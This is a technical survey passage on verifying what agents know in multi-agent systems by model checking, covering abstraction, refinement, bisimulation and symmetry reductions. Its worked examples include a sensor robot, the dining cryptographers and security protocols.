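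The sets in a quotient do not overlap, so one contains another only if they are equal. The may links and the must links are therefore the same, and both join states with the same abstract local state. For the robot with the merged memory, this again makes K(b = 1) false instead of undefined. The order on local states does not prevent this mistake, so the method depends on a further condition.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio call an abstraction admissible if any two concrete global states in the same abstract global state are reachable from each other. This condition applies to every combination of local states, including those that no run from an initial state produces. They prove that for admissible abstractions, both true and false answers carry over to the concrete system.

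Only the false answers need the admissibility condition. Suppose Kᵢφ is false at S because φ is false at T and there is a must link from S to T. Let l be agent i's local state in a concrete state g in S. By the definition of a must link, l also belongs to the agent's set in T. We must now find a reachable concrete state in T where the agent's local state is l. Admissibility lets us turn an abstract run to T into a concrete one by adding steps wherever the pieces do not join up. The concrete run ends in T, and every other combination of local states in T is reachable from there, including one with l.

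The merged memory violates admissibility because one abstract state contains both m = 1 and m = 0 together with b = 1, and no run leads from one of these to the other. The theorem therefore does not apply, so the wrong answer is not a counterexample.

However, the condition excludes nearly every other abstraction an engineer might want for the robot. The obstacle never moves, so no run leads from distance 0 to distance 1, and merging these distances into "near" is not admissible. The same applies to merging any values that stay fixed within a run. Merging readings fails because the condition also applies to combinations that never occur. If readings 0 and 1 form one class, distance 9 with a reading of 0 would have to be able to lead to distance 9 with a reading of 1, but at that distance the sensor emits only 8 or 9. No admissible abstraction of the robot merges two different local states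 of either the robot or the environment.

Taken literally, the definition also requires every concrete state to be reachable from itself in at least one step. The robot never returns to having no reading, so even an abstraction that merges nothing is inadmissible. Allowing zero steps would solve this, but not the problem with fixed values.

Admissibility excludes some harmless abstractions. Suppose the robot's local state also contains a serial number that stays fixed during a run and is unrelated to everything else. Merging the serial numbers cannot hide any knowledge of d or b, but it is inadmissible because no run changes the number. A weaker condition is enough for the step of finding a reachable state with l, namely that every combination of local states within a reachable abstract state is reachable. The exact local state then gives no more information about the others than the abstract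 one does. Merging the serial numbers meets this condition, unlike merging the memory.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio conjecture that admissibility holds in most cases of interest, and say that this needs further study. The conjecture suits systems such as a pair of counters that can move up and down freely. It looks doubtful for ignorance requirements, because secrets such as votes, keys and hands of cards often stay fixed during a run, and agents often remember what they have seen.

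Their logic includes distributed and common knowledge but no temporal operators. A system satisfies a formula if the formula is true at all reachable states, so the logic can still express that an agent never knows something. It cannot express that an agent eventually learns something or knows what will happen next. Belardinelli and Lomuscio note that admissibility is not always enough to preserve more complex temporal properties.

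### Adding temporal operators

Other three-valued methods do cover time. Enea and Dima's preservation results hold for infinite paths and for finite paths that cannot continue. But according to Belardinelli and Lomuscio, Enea and Dima's method has no counterpart to may and must links and preserves only the universal and existential fragments of the logic. The universal fragment allows "on all paths" and K, and the existential fragment allows "on some path" and K under a negation. On this description, neither fragment contains AG ¬K(b = 1), which requires that the robot never know that b = 1 on any path, because the formula combines "on all paths" with K under a negation.

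*Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015) covers every formula of a logic that includes CTLK and can also express what groups of agents can bring about. For all of these formulas, true and false answers carry over from the abstract model to the original. But its truth condition for knowledge is restrictive. Kᵢφ is false at a state only if φ is false at that same state. If φ is true there but false at another state the agent cannot exclude, Kᵢφ is undefined.

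This makes it easy to prove that false answers carry over to the concrete state. If Kᵢφ is false at the abstract state, then φ is false there, so φ is also false at the concrete state. Kᵢφ must then be false at the concrete state too, because an agent cannot know something false. The only must links are from each state to itself. Lomuscio and Michaliszyn considered the more natural rule, under which Kᵢφ is false if φ is false at any state the agent cannot tell from the present one. They rejected it because false answers would no longer carry over, as happens with the robot whose memory was merged.

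Under their rule, a checker can never prove that an agent is ignorant of something true. For a robot that never receives any information about the visitor, K(b = 1) is undefined whenever b = 1. Splitting the abstract states does not help, because the answer stays undefined even if nothing is merged, as an example by Lomuscio and Michaliszyn shows. In it, an agent with only one local state cannot tell a state where q is true from one where q is false, and whether it knows q in the first state is undefined. So although the rule covers all formulas, it gives no useful answer for those that express privacy.

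In their main example, a sender transmits 32 bits over a channel that may drop messages. The specification is a positive knowledge requirement: the sender and the channel together should be able to ensure that the receiver knows a given bit. The requirement is true in the abstraction, which has four states, compared with about 10¹⁹ reachable states in the concrete system. However, what the receiver should know is a fact about its own memory. An agent always knows its own local state, so the knowledge operator K makes no difference to whether this formula is true, and the example provides little evidence of how well the method handles knowledge.

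A year later, in *Verification of Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction against ATLK Specifications*, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn extended the approach to programs with unbounded integers and built it into a version of MCMAS. Their abstraction has may and must versions of protocols and steps, but not of indistinguishability, and it keeps the strict rule for K. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn also keep that rule in *Agent-Based Refinement for Predicate Abstraction of Multi-Agent Systems*, where they split abstract states after an undefined answer.

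Later papers also apply three-valued methods to strategies. *Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* introduces may and must strategies for agents that see only part of the global state. *An Abstraction-refinement Framework for Verifying Strategic Properties in Multi-agent Systems* covers such agents when they have perfect recall.

### From a design to its implementation

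A design usually leaves choices open, so it is an abstraction of the systems that implement it. Suppose a design lets the badge reader either mark the robot's memory cell or leave it empty at the first step, whatever the value of b. Under this design, the robot never knows b. A programmer implementing it then chooses to have the reader mark the cell exactly when there is a visitor.

Every run of this implementation is also a run of the design, so it satisfies every K-free "on all paths" requirement that the design satisfies. But in the implementation the robot knows b after the first step, because the programmer removed the runs with a mark and no visitor, and with them the states that had prevented the robot from knowing b. Removing runs preserves ACTLK requirements, since the implementation's states and indistinguishabilities all occur in the design. It can violate ignorance requirements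 and, for the same reason, security requirements that compare several runs.

To preserve an agent's ignorance, an implementation has to keep a counterpart of every state that the agent considers possible in the design. Van der Meyden and Wilke, in *Preservation of Epistemic Properties in Security Protocol Implementations*, identify a case where this works. In their designs, agents can send messages over ideal private channels, which reveal nothing to anyone but the recipient. In the implementation, the sender and recipient exchange a fresh key over a private channel before the protocol starts. The sender then encrypts the message with this key and broadcasts the result.

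Let E(k, x) be the encryption of message x with key k. Van der Meyden and Wilke use two security conditions:

- *Possibilistic security*: for any messages x and y and any key k, there is a key k′ with E(k, x) = E(k′, y). Every encrypted message could therefore have come from any original message.
- *Perfect secrecy*: for a randomly generated key, every original message is equally likely to produce a given encrypted message.

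If the encryption is possibilistically secure, a formula about what the agents know at the end of the protocol is true of the design exactly when it is true of the implementation. If the formula also involves the probabilities that agents assign, this equivalence requires the encryption to have perfect secrecy.

A sender combines a secret bit with a random key bit, broadcasting 0 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ. An eavesdropper who hears a 1 does not know the secret, because it could be 1 with a key of 0, or 0 with a key of 1. This is true even if the key is 0 in 90% of cases. But if both values of the secret were equally likely beforehand, the eavesdropper now gives the value 1 a probability of 0.9. With a fair key bit, the probability stays at one half.

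The proof maps each state of the implementation to a state of the design by leaving out the keys and the encrypted messages. If an agent cannot tell two states apart in the implementation, it cannot tell the corresponding design states apart either. The converse needs the security condition. Suppose the message was x, but in the design an eavesdropper cannot rule out y. In the implementation, the eavesdropper has also heard E(k, x). By possibilistic security, some key k′ encrypts y to the same message, so the eavesdropper cannot tell the state with y and k′ from the actual one. Every link in the design is therefore a must link, so both knowledge and ignorance carry over from the design to the implementation.

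One of the protocols this covers is an oblivious transfer protocol by Ronald Rivest. Alice has two different messages, and Bob wants to receive one of them without Alice learning which. Bob must not learn anything about the other message, except that it differs from the one he gets. A trusted third party, Ted, helps in four steps:

1. Ted sends Alice two random strings, r₀ and r₁. He sends Bob a random bit d and only the string r_d.
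2. Bob wants message number c. He announces whether c equals d.
3. Alice uses the strings to mask her messages and announces both results. If Bob has said "equal", she masks message 0 with r₀ and message 1 with r₁, and otherwise the other way round.
4. Bob removes the mask from message c, because its mask is r_d in either case.

Alice does not know c because she does not know d, and Bob cannot read the other message because he lacks its mask. Both facts depend on Ted's messages being private. A designer can check these facts in a model with ideal channels, which is smaller because it contains no keys or encrypted messages. By the theorem, they also hold in the version with encryption.

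The theorem assumes a passive adversary, who listens but cannot block or forge messages. It also assumes at least as many keys as possible messages, which possibilistic security needs because each key decrypts a given encrypted message to only one original. Most everyday encryption uses short keys for long messages, so someone who hears an encrypted message "knows" that many originals are impossible, even if no computer could work out which ones. This counts as a leak under the truth condition for K, which treats every agent as a perfect reasoner.

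## Choosing which states to merge and correcting the choice

In the examples so far, an engineer who already understood the robot chose the classes by hand. For a large program, a tool has to propose them, and its first proposal is often too coarse. A failed check may then be due to either the system or the abstraction. The tool can determine which by comparing the counterexample with the concrete system. If the counterexample does not occur there, the tool splits the classes that produced it and checks again.

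### Finding the classes

Predicate abstraction merges local states that agree on a chosen list of tests, such as "r ≥ 4". In their 2016 method, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn take these tests from the program and the specification. Their tool goes through four steps for each agent:

1. Collect the tests in the agent's protocol, in the definitions of the atomic facts and in the specification, leaving out any test that involves another agent's variables.
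2. Drop every test that is equivalent to an earlier one or to its negation. For example, "counter ≤ 0" and "counter > 0" count as one test.
3. Make one abstract local state for each combination of results that some concrete local state produces.
4. Add a step between two abstract local states if some member of the first can step to some member of the second.

The second and fourth steps rely on an SMT solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. The three-valued check also needs the transitions that every member of a class can make. The solver could not handle the queries for these, so the tool includes such a transition only if its action can lead from the class to just one other abstract state.

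For the robot and the requirement AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)), the only test on the reading is r ≥ 4. "None" fails this test, so it is merged with the readings 0 to 3. The ten distances stay separate because the environment's protocol specifies which emissions each distance permits, and its tests distinguish them all. The resulting system has 17 reachable states, compared with 38 in the concrete system and five in the quotient built by hand. It is sufficient to prove the requirement, and nobody has to choose the classes.

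Lomuscio and Michaliszyn tried the tool on a sender that transmits several unbounded integers to a receiver. The specification was that whenever the receiver has finished, it knows that the sender has finished too. This is a better test of K than their earlier 32-bit example, because the fact the receiver knows is about another agent. The tool proved the specification in every case they tried. With two integers, the abstraction had six states and took about half a second to build. With twenty, it had 4.2 million states and took 98 minutes to build, but less than four seconds to check. These times can't be compared with a run on the concrete system, because that system is infinite. The tool could not determine whether the transmission ever ends, because it had merged all positive values of a number into one class, in which the abstract sender can go on sending forever.

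In *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio combine this approach with techniques for systems with an unbounded number of agents.

Data abstraction starts from values instead of tests. It divides each variable's range into classes, and the new program stores only the class. A condition holds for a class if at least one value in the class meets it, and an assignment can lead to any class that contains a possible result. The classes can be based on the values named in the specification, as when Cohen and colleagues kept one value, d₀, separate and merged all the others. Russo's thesis automates data abstraction for MCMAS programs. Hiding a variable is the extreme case, in which all its values form one class.

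### Checking a counterexample to a knowledge formula

If p is an atomic fact, a counterexample to AG p is a single path from an initial state to a state where p is false. A counterexample to AG Kᵢφ must show that agent i cannot rule out a state where φ is false. It needs one path to the present state and another to a state where φ is false and agent i has the same local state. The second path is needed to show that this other state is reachable, because unreachable states do not affect what an agent knows.

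Koleini, Ritter and Ryan (2013), in *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies*, check both paths of an abstract counterexample against the concrete system. They follow each path step by step and keep the set of concrete states that match it so far. The counterexample is real only if neither set becomes empty and the agent has the same local state in at least one state from each final set.

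We can apply this check to the false alarm that arose from merging all ten sensor emissions into the single action *emit*. In that quotient, AG(go → K(d ≥ 3)) fails when the obstacle is far and the reading is high, because the robot cannot rule out a near obstacle with a high reading.

| | Path to the present state | Path to the other state |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract start | far, none | near, none |
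| Matching concrete states | 7 | 3 |
| Abstract state after *emit* | far, high | near, high |
| Matching concrete states | 17 | 0 |

The second path does not exist in the concrete system, because an obstacle at distance 0, 1 or 2 permits only emissions 0 to 3 and a high reading requires an emission from 4 to 9. Splitting *emit* between 3 and 4 removes the false alarm and gives the five-state quotient again. Splitting the distances or readings instead would not help. Even if they were all separate, the single action would still allow every reading at every distance, so the robot would never know that d ≥ 3.

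The same check detects the faulty robot that goes at a reading of 3, even though its quotient has the same structure as the sound robot's. Both paths are real for the faulty robot, and they can end in the same local state because an obstacle at 2 and an obstacle at 4 can each produce a reading of 3.

A counterexample can also be false when both of its paths are real, if the abstraction merges local states that the agent can tell apart. Suppose the engineer merges only the readings, into 0 to 3 and 4 to 9, and checks that a robot with a reading knows d ≥ 7 whenever the obstacle is at 9. The concrete robot does know this, because its reading is then 8 or 9. The abstract robot knows only that its reading is between 4 and 9, so it cannot rule out an obstacle at 3. Both situations occur in the concrete system, but the robot can tell them apart because an obstacle at 3 never gives a reading above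 4. Splitting the upper class between 7 and 8 removes the false counterexample. The one in the card game, where the abstraction dropped the players' memory, had the same cause.

Koleini and colleagues also point out that counterexamples to formulas combining knowledge and time branch like trees, and each branch may be real on its own even though no concrete state fits them all. For example, the concrete robot satisfies the requirement that whenever it has a reading and the obstacle is at 3 or beyond, either it knows that d ≥ 3 or its next reading cannot be 9. If an abstraction merges the distances into near and far and the readings 0 to 8 into one class, the requirement fails at a far obstacle with a reading in that class. The next reading can be 9 only if the obstacle is at 8 or 9, but the robot can fail to know that d ≥ 3 only if the obstacle is at 3 or 4. To detect such cases, Koleini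 and colleagues trace each branch backwards as well and keep only the concrete states that all the branches share.

### Refinement for access control

Koleini and colleagues use these checks in a loop called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The input is an access-control policy (rules about who may read or change which facts), a finite set of people and objects, a condition on the initial states, and a requirement. Their tool translates the policy into an interpreted system, hides every variable that does not appear in the requirement, and passes the result to MCMAS. If MCMAS returns a counterexample that turns out to be false, the tool restores some hidden variables and tries again.

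To choose these variables, the tool finds the point where the counterexample fails and describes the two incompatible sets of states there with Boolean formulas. It then searches for a short clause of one formula that contradicts the other, and restores the variables in that clause. For example, if the robot's reading is stored as four bits, the leading bit is 1 for readings 8 and 9 and 0 for readings 4 to 7, so restoring that bit produces the split needed above. The loop always terminates because the system is finite and, in the worst case, the tool restores every variable.

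The case study is a conference review system in which a reviewer, Alice, has also submitted a paper. She can see how many papers each colleague has been assigned, and she can see which papers they are unless the paper is her own. If a colleague's total is one more than the number of papers she can see, that colleague is reviewing hers. Older tools that equated knowledge with permission to read missed this leak. Koleini and colleagues measured two requirements that apply after all papers have been assigned.

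| Requirement | Time without abstraction | Time with refinement | Variables in the decision diagrams | Refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author knows who the reviewer is | 6,546 s | 174 s | 180 reduced to 98 | 12, automatic |
| The author does not know who the reviewer is | 6,577 s | 148 s | 180 reduced to 80 | 7, with a user's help |

The checks ran about 38 and 44 times faster, but both figures come from one small case study. The tool generates the whole concrete model before abstracting it, and Koleini and colleagues report that this accounts for part of the remaining time. The approach would therefore need changes for systems whose concrete model is too large to generate.

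The second requirement needed a user's help because K appears under a negation in it. A violation is a path to a state where the author knows who the reviewer is. Knowledge of such a fact carries over from the abstract system to the concrete one, so the tool only has to check that path. But if the abstract system satisfies the requirement, there is no counterexample to show which variables to restore, and the author may not know who the reviewer is only because states were merged. The tool then asks the user which hidden variables in the author's local state to restore, and repeats this until it finds a real violation or has restored the whole local state.

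Even with the local state fully restored, a positive answer does not prove ignorance, because spurious states can make an agent seem not to know something it does know, as happened for the robot with the merged write actions. In the case study the loop ended when it found the leak, so the time saved applies to finding a violation, not to proving that there is none.

### Refinement after an undefined answer

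In a three-valued abstraction, refinement starts from an undefined answer instead of a counterexample. The 2015 method of Lomuscio and Michaliszyn first merges states that permit the same actions and agree on the atomic facts in the formula. If the answer is undefined, it finds a smallest undefined part of the formula and splits the abstract states where that part is undefined. The method always terminates on a finite system, but it may barely reduce the number of states. For the sender with 32 bits, it began with two abstract states when checking whether the sender and the channel can ensure that an acknowledgement arrives. After refinement, only the states with an acknowledgement were still merged. The abstraction then had about 10¹⁹ states, and merging had removed less than a billionth of the original total.

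The agent-based refinement of Belardinelli and colleagues also covers infinite systems. It takes a predicate abstraction and a formula whose value is undefined in it, and searches for a "failure pair", which is an abstract state and a part of the formula that is undefined there although all its own parts have definite values. The idea goes back to Ball and Kupferman's *An abstraction refinement framework for multi agent systems* (2006), which treats games but has no knowledge operator.

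If the undefined part is Kᵢφ, then φ is true at the abstract state but false at another where agent i has the same abstract local state. The algorithm picks two different concrete local states from the class that this local state represents and computes a Craig interpolant for them, which is a formula that follows from the description of one, contradicts the description of the other and uses only their shared vocabulary. Since both descriptions are of agent i, the interpolant is a test on agent i's own variables, and adding it to the agent's tests splits the class.

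For the readings 9 and 4, both "r ≥ 5" and "r ≥ 8" are interpolants. In the example with the obstacle at 9, adding the test r ≥ 8 settles the answer, while adding r ≥ 5 leaves it undefined. The algorithm may also start from a different pair, because it accepts any two different members of the class and does not check which readings occur at which distance. Koleini and colleagues use this information to choose the split, but they need the concrete model to get it.

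The method is not guaranteed to terminate, because an infinite system can be split endlessly. Splitting also doesn't help when the agent is ignorant of something true, because the method keeps the strict rule for K, which always leaves undefined whether the agent knows it.

Their worked example is an auction in which each bid raises the price by 1 and each bidder has a limited budget. The formula is true if the bidders have common knowledge that the auction will end. For a bidder with a budget of 10, the first abstraction merges the prices from 1 to 9, so the price appears able to stay in that range forever. The first interpolant adds the test "at most 2", and further rounds separate every price up to the budget, after which the formula is true. The example shows that the loop can succeed on an infinite system, although Belardinelli and colleagues give no timings. But it never uses the rule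 for splitting on knowledge, because the undefined part was about the next step in time.

### When a true answer can become false again

An ACTLK formula that is true in an abstraction stays true after every split, because the coarser system still simulates the finer one. Other formulas can alternate between true and false as splitting continues. Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026), in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*, study these changes for CTL, without a knowledge operator. They use formulas called "switches", which can always be made true or made false by further refinement. They also discuss work by Bozzelli and colleagues that applies refinement to models of agents' knowledge, but in that work a refinement may remove steps from the system.

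Ignorance requirements can also switch between true and false as an abstraction is refined. Suppose the badge reader copies the visitor bit b into the robot's memory only when a service switch is on, and the switch is always off. The concrete robot never learns b. If an abstraction hides both the switch and the memory, the ignorance requirement is true. Restoring only the memory makes it false, because the abstract reader may now copy b. Restoring the switch as well makes it true again. An engineer who stops refining at the first "true" would be right about this robot, but the requirement would also be true at that stage if the switch were on and the robot did learn b.

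## Reductions that preserve knowledge formulas in both directions

A reduction is exact if every CTLK formula has the same truth value in the smaller system as in the original. If an ignorance requirement is true in the smaller system, an engineer can therefore conclude that it is true in the original, without refining the reduction. However, an exact reduction can usually merge fewer states than an inexact one.

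### Matching steps and indistinguishability both ways

A simulation finds an abstract counterpart for every step and every indistinguishability of the concrete system. A bisimulation also does this in the opposite direction. It is a relation between the reachable states of two systems that meets four conditions:

- *Initial states*: every initial state of either system matches an initial state of the other.
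- *Labels*: matching states agree on all atomic facts that the formulas use.
- *Steps*: if g matches g′ and one of them can step to some state, the other can step to a state that matches it.
- *Indistinguishability*: if g matches g′ and agent i cannot tell one of them from some state, then agent i cannot tell the other from a state that matches it.

Matching states satisfy the same CTLK formulas. The proof is again by induction on formula length, but it now shows that φ is true at g if and only if it is true at g′. Negation, which the one-way proof could not handle, follows immediately. For knowledge, the one-way argument shows that Kᵢφ is true at a concrete state if it is true at the matching abstract state. This argument uses only the condition on indistinguishability and the assumption that φ carries over. Both now hold in either direction, so exchanging the two systems in the argument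 proves the converse.

*Abstraction for Epistemic Model Checking of Dining Cryptographers-based Protocols* (Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden, 2010) uses a version without time that allows the two systems to have different agents and atomic facts, as long as they share those in the formula.

### Why temporal formulas are not enough

Suppose that d ≥ 3 is the only atomic fact. The obstacle never moves, so the 38-state robot satisfies the same temporal formulas as a system with two initial states, near and far, each of which can step only to itself. The engineer still has to decide whether the robot can tell these two states apart. If it cannot, AG ¬K(d ≥ 3) is true of the two-state system, and if it can, AG(d ≥ 3 → K(d ≥ 3)) is true. Both formulas are false of the 38-state robot, which knows that d ≥ 3 in only some of the states where this holds, so neither choice preserves every formula about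 knowledge.

The smallest exact system for this robot has 16 reachable states. It merges the distances into 0, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9, and both the readings and the emissions into 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9. For example, readings of 4 and 5 can each occur with an obstacle at 3–4 or 5–6, but with no other class of distances. The two readings in each of the other pairs also share the same classes of distances, so every pair of indistinguishable states in the smaller system corresponds to a pair of indistinguishable concrete states. The system also preserves the fact "go". Unlike the five-state quotient, it gives the right answer for K(d < 3), which is true exactly when the reading is 0 or 1.

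No smaller system is exact, because CTLK formulas can separate all these classes. Consider

d ≥ 3 ∧ EX ¬K(d ≥ 3),

which means that the obstacle is at 3 or beyond but the robot may not know this after the next reading. It is true exactly when the obstacle is at 3 or 4. An engineer can therefore express "d ≥ 5" as "d ≥ 3, and this formula is false". Putting that in place of d ≥ 3 gives a formula that picks out distances 5 and 6, and so on. If the distances had no upper limit, this would go on forever. The unlimited robot therefore has no finite exact counterpart, although the five-state quotient is enough to prove that it goes only when it knows that d ≥ 3.

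### Symmetry among agents

When several agents run the same program, many states differ only in which agent is in which local state. In *A symmetry reduction technique for model checking temporal-epistemic logic*, Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009) keep one initial state from each such group. One of their examples is the muddy children puzzle. Some of n children have mud on their foreheads, and each child sees every forehead except her own. Their father says that at least one child is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any child knows if she is muddy. If k children are muddy, they work it out in round k. There are 2ⁿ initial states, but just n + 1 if only the number of muddy children matters.

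Simply deleting the other initial states would give the children knowledge they do not have. Suppose we keep only one state with exactly one muddy child, the one where child 2 is muddy. If no child is actually muddy, then before the father speaks, child 1 sees only clean foreheads and cannot rule out being muddy herself. But the reduced system has no state where only she is muddy, so in that system she would know that she is clean.

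Cohen and colleagues avoid this by changing the truth condition for K. To evaluate Kᵢφ, the checker goes through every kept state and every permitted renaming of the agents. If a renaming turns a kept state into one that agent i cannot tell from the present state, the checker evaluates φ at the kept state, with the names in φ changed to match. Here, swapping children 1 and 2 turns the kept state into the deleted one, so the checker tests whether child 2 is muddy in the kept state instead of whether child 1 is muddy in the deleted state. Child 2 is muddy in the kept state, so child 1 does not know that she is clean.

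With this truth condition, the reduction is exact for every CTLK formula, provided the renamings change neither the system nor the meaning of the formula. The renamed agents must have the same protocol and update rule, and the set of initial states must be symmetric. Any renaming preserves the meaning of a formula such as "no agent i ever knows that another agent j paid". If a formula singles out one agent, the renamings may have to keep that agent's name unchanged.

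For 16 muddy children, the reduction cut the checking time from 2,082 seconds to 37. Memory use fell much less, because evaluating the new truth condition creates additional decision diagrams. The dining cryptographers sit in a circle, so the reduction can use only rotations and removes fewer states. With 14 cryptographers, it cut the number of states from 737,280 to 98,304 and the time from 302 seconds to 9. Both puzzles are unusually symmetric, so most systems will probably benefit less.

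### Symmetry among data values

*A data symmetry reduction technique for temporal-epistemic logic* (Cohen, Dam and colleagues, 2009), by the same group, applies the idea to data values. Suppose a sender has a bit to transmit, and a receiver has its own bit with an arbitrary initial value. Swapping 0 and 1 everywhere leaves the system's behaviour unchanged, so an engineer might keep only the initial states where the sender's bit is 1. In the reduced system, the receiver could tell from its own bit whether the two bits agree, which it cannot do in the original system.

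The solution is again to change the truth condition for K, this time so that an agent cannot tell apart two local states that differ only by a renaming of the values. The receiver's 0 and 1 look the same to it, so it does not know whether the bits agree. The agent loses its knowledge of particular values, but the formulas cannot express that knowledge anyway, because the method requires every atomic fact to stay the same when the values are renamed. This condition allows "the two bits agree" but rules out "the bit is 1". The theorem as it stands therefore does not cover the requirement that the robot never know whether b = 0 or b = 1.

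Renaming must also leave the system's steps and initial states unchanged. This holds if the program only copies and compares such values and never names a specific one, which a tool can check from the program text. To evaluate K, the tool only has to check whether the same variables are equal to each other in both local states and whether all other data have the same values, so it does not need to try out the renamings.

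Cohen and colleagues tested the method on the Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, in which agents authenticate each other by exchanging unpredictable numbers called nonces. The specification requires nested knowledge. An agent that has finished the protocol must know that some partner agrees with it on names and nonces, and that this partner knows that some agent agrees with it in turn. With five agents, the reduction cut the number of states from 651,600 to 905 and the checking time from 7,716 seconds to 9. The number of states fell by a factor of 720, the number of ways to rearrange six nonces, one for each agent and one for the attacker. With seven agents, the reduced check took 91 seconds, while the full check did not finish within 24 hours.

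### Skipping equivalent orders of actions

When two consecutive actions involve different agents, their order does not affect the resulting state. Partial-order reduction explores one order and skips the other and its intermediate state. *Partial order reductions for model checking temporal-epistemic logics over interleaved multi-agent systems* (Lomuscio, Penczek and Qu, 2010) extends this method to formulas about knowledge. The paper assumes that only one action happens at a time, although several agents may perform it together.

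Let J be the set of agents whose knowledge the formula mentions. At each state, the algorithm may explore only some of the available actions if these conditions hold:

- No other action that shares an agent with a chosen action can happen before one of the chosen actions.
- Every cycle among the explored states contains a state where the algorithm explores all actions, so it never postpones an action forever.
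- The chosen actions do not change any atomic fact.
- The chosen actions do not involve any agent in J.

The condition on J, added to handle knowledge, ensures that each skipped state has an explored counterpart with the same atomic facts and the same local states for all agents in J. An agent in J that cannot rule out the skipped state therefore cannot rule out the counterpart either.

Under these conditions, the reduction is exact for linear-time formulas with K but without "next". For branching-time formulas, the algorithm must also explore either a single action or all of them at each state. "Next" is excluded because skipping states changes the number of steps, so a fact that becomes true after two steps in the original system may become true after one in the reduced system.

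The size of the reduction varies widely. In one example, trains share a tunnel controlled by a signal, and a train in the tunnel must know that no other train is there. With ten trains, the original system has more than 2,000 states and the reduced one has 39, and the reduction is equally large for linear and branching time. Lomuscio and colleagues also checked that a cryptographer who has not paid comes to know that one of the others has, but not which one. With eight cryptographers and linear time, the reduction cut the number of states from about 15.1 million to 0.9 million and the time from 4,723 seconds to 228. For branching time, the method that covers all formulas gave a reduction of less than 1%.

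### Replacing the cryptographers' coins

The general version of the dining cryptographers protocol lets one agent broadcast a bit anonymously. Each agent has a message bit, and certain pairs share random secret bits called keys. Each agent adds its message to its keys and announces whether the sum is odd. Like the coins, the keys cancel out, so the announcements together reveal only whether the sum of the messages is odd. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden replace this protocol with a trusted third party, who receives the messages over private channels and announces only whether their sum is odd. The smaller system has no keys, so it has none of the states that differ only in their keys.

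They prove that the two versions are bisimilar with respect to what agents know once the protocol has finished. The harder direction is to show that the real protocol reveals no more than the third party does. Suppose that, with the third party, an agent cannot exclude certain other messages with the same sum. In the real protocol, this agent also knows its own keys and hears every announcement. But the other messages would produce the same announcements if the keys it does not know had different values, so it cannot exclude them there either.

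Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden state this result for any arrangement of keys, but it holds only if removing any one agent leaves the others linked by shared keys, directly or through intermediate agents. A circle meets this condition. If three agents stand in a line and only neighbours share keys, the middle agent knows the only key each of the others has and can read both their messages. With a third party, it would learn only whether these messages are equal.

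The theorem covers nested knowledge and assumes perfect recall. Its formulas contain no temporal operators and cannot mention the keys. The theorem does not extend to distributed knowledge. With four agents in a circle, two agents opposite each other could read the others' messages by pooling their keys, but pooling what they learn from a third party would reveal only whether those messages are equal. In general, a bisimulation that treats each agent separately need not preserve what a group would know by pooling its information.

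The theorem also covers protocols with many rounds, so Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden could apply it to Chaum's protocol for anonymous broadcasting, which they had earlier checked without the abstraction. In this protocol, agents use some rounds to reserve slots and others to send messages in them. With three agents, checking anonymity took 7,400 seconds without the abstraction and 18 seconds with it. With four and five agents, the checker ran out of memory without the abstraction. With it, the check took about 4 minutes for four agents and about 33 minutes for five.

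These checks revealed that an agent can learn from a clash that other slots are free of clashes. Suppose there are four agents and four slots, one agent asks for slot 3, and the announcements show requests only for slots 1 and 4. Another agent must also have asked for slot 3, because two requests for the same slot cancel out. The remaining two agents account for slots 1 and 4, so the first agent knows that neither slot has a clash. Al-Bataineh and van der Meyden found a formula for when an agent knows that a slot is free of clashes and confirmed it for three, four and five agents. They conjecture that it holds for any number.

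### Systems with any number of agents

Checking systems of a few sizes proves that a requirement holds for all sizes only if larger systems behave like one of those checked. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) call a number of agents a cut-off if checking the system of that size is enough to determine whether the requirement holds for any number of agents.

In a simple case, two or more robots face the same obstacle, each with its own sensor. We match each state of the group with the state of a two-robot system that has the same distance d to the obstacle and the same readings for robots 1 and 2. The other robots' readings can be anything that the distance allows, and they do not affect robots 1 and 2. The relation is therefore a bisimulation for formulas that mention only robots 1 and 2, such as "robot 1 knows that robot 2 knows that d ≥ 3", and checking the two-robot system is enough. It would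 not be enough if the robots' behaviour depended on the size of the group, for example if they behaved differently in groups of fifty or more.

The problem is undecidable in general, so the method needs restrictions on how agents interact. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2016), in *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, identify three classes of systems and give a procedure for finding cut-offs in each. Kouvaros's 2015 thesis of the same title shows that its procedures are sound, meaning their answers are correct, and that for one class verification is decidable and the procedure is complete. Its test systems include cache coherence protocols and algorithms that keep a swarm of robots together.

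Two extensions relax the assumption of a fixed group of working agents. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) checks whether a specification holds for every group in which the ratio of faulty to working agents stays below a given threshold. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues) covers agents that join and leave while the system runs.

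### Agents that handle unlimited data

A system with a fixed number of agents can still be infinite if the agents handle data such as order numbers. *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi, 2013) studies agents whose local states are databases. Its logic adds "for all" and "there is" to CTLK, so it can express that for every order, the supplier eventually knows whether the customer has paid. Checking such formulas is undecidable in general, but if the system is bounded and uniform, then for each formula there is a finite system that satisfies it exactly when the original does.

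A system is bounded if the number of different values it contains at any moment never exceeds a fixed limit, though a run may still use infinitely many values over time. A system is uniform, roughly, if renaming the values does not change what it can do, which is again a form of data symmetry. If a system is both bounded and uniform, a finite supply of values is enough, because the system can reuse a value that has disappeared from all the databases as if it were new. Formulas with more variables need a larger supply, since a variable can still refer to a value that has disappeared. Under these restrictions, checking is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with exponential memory.

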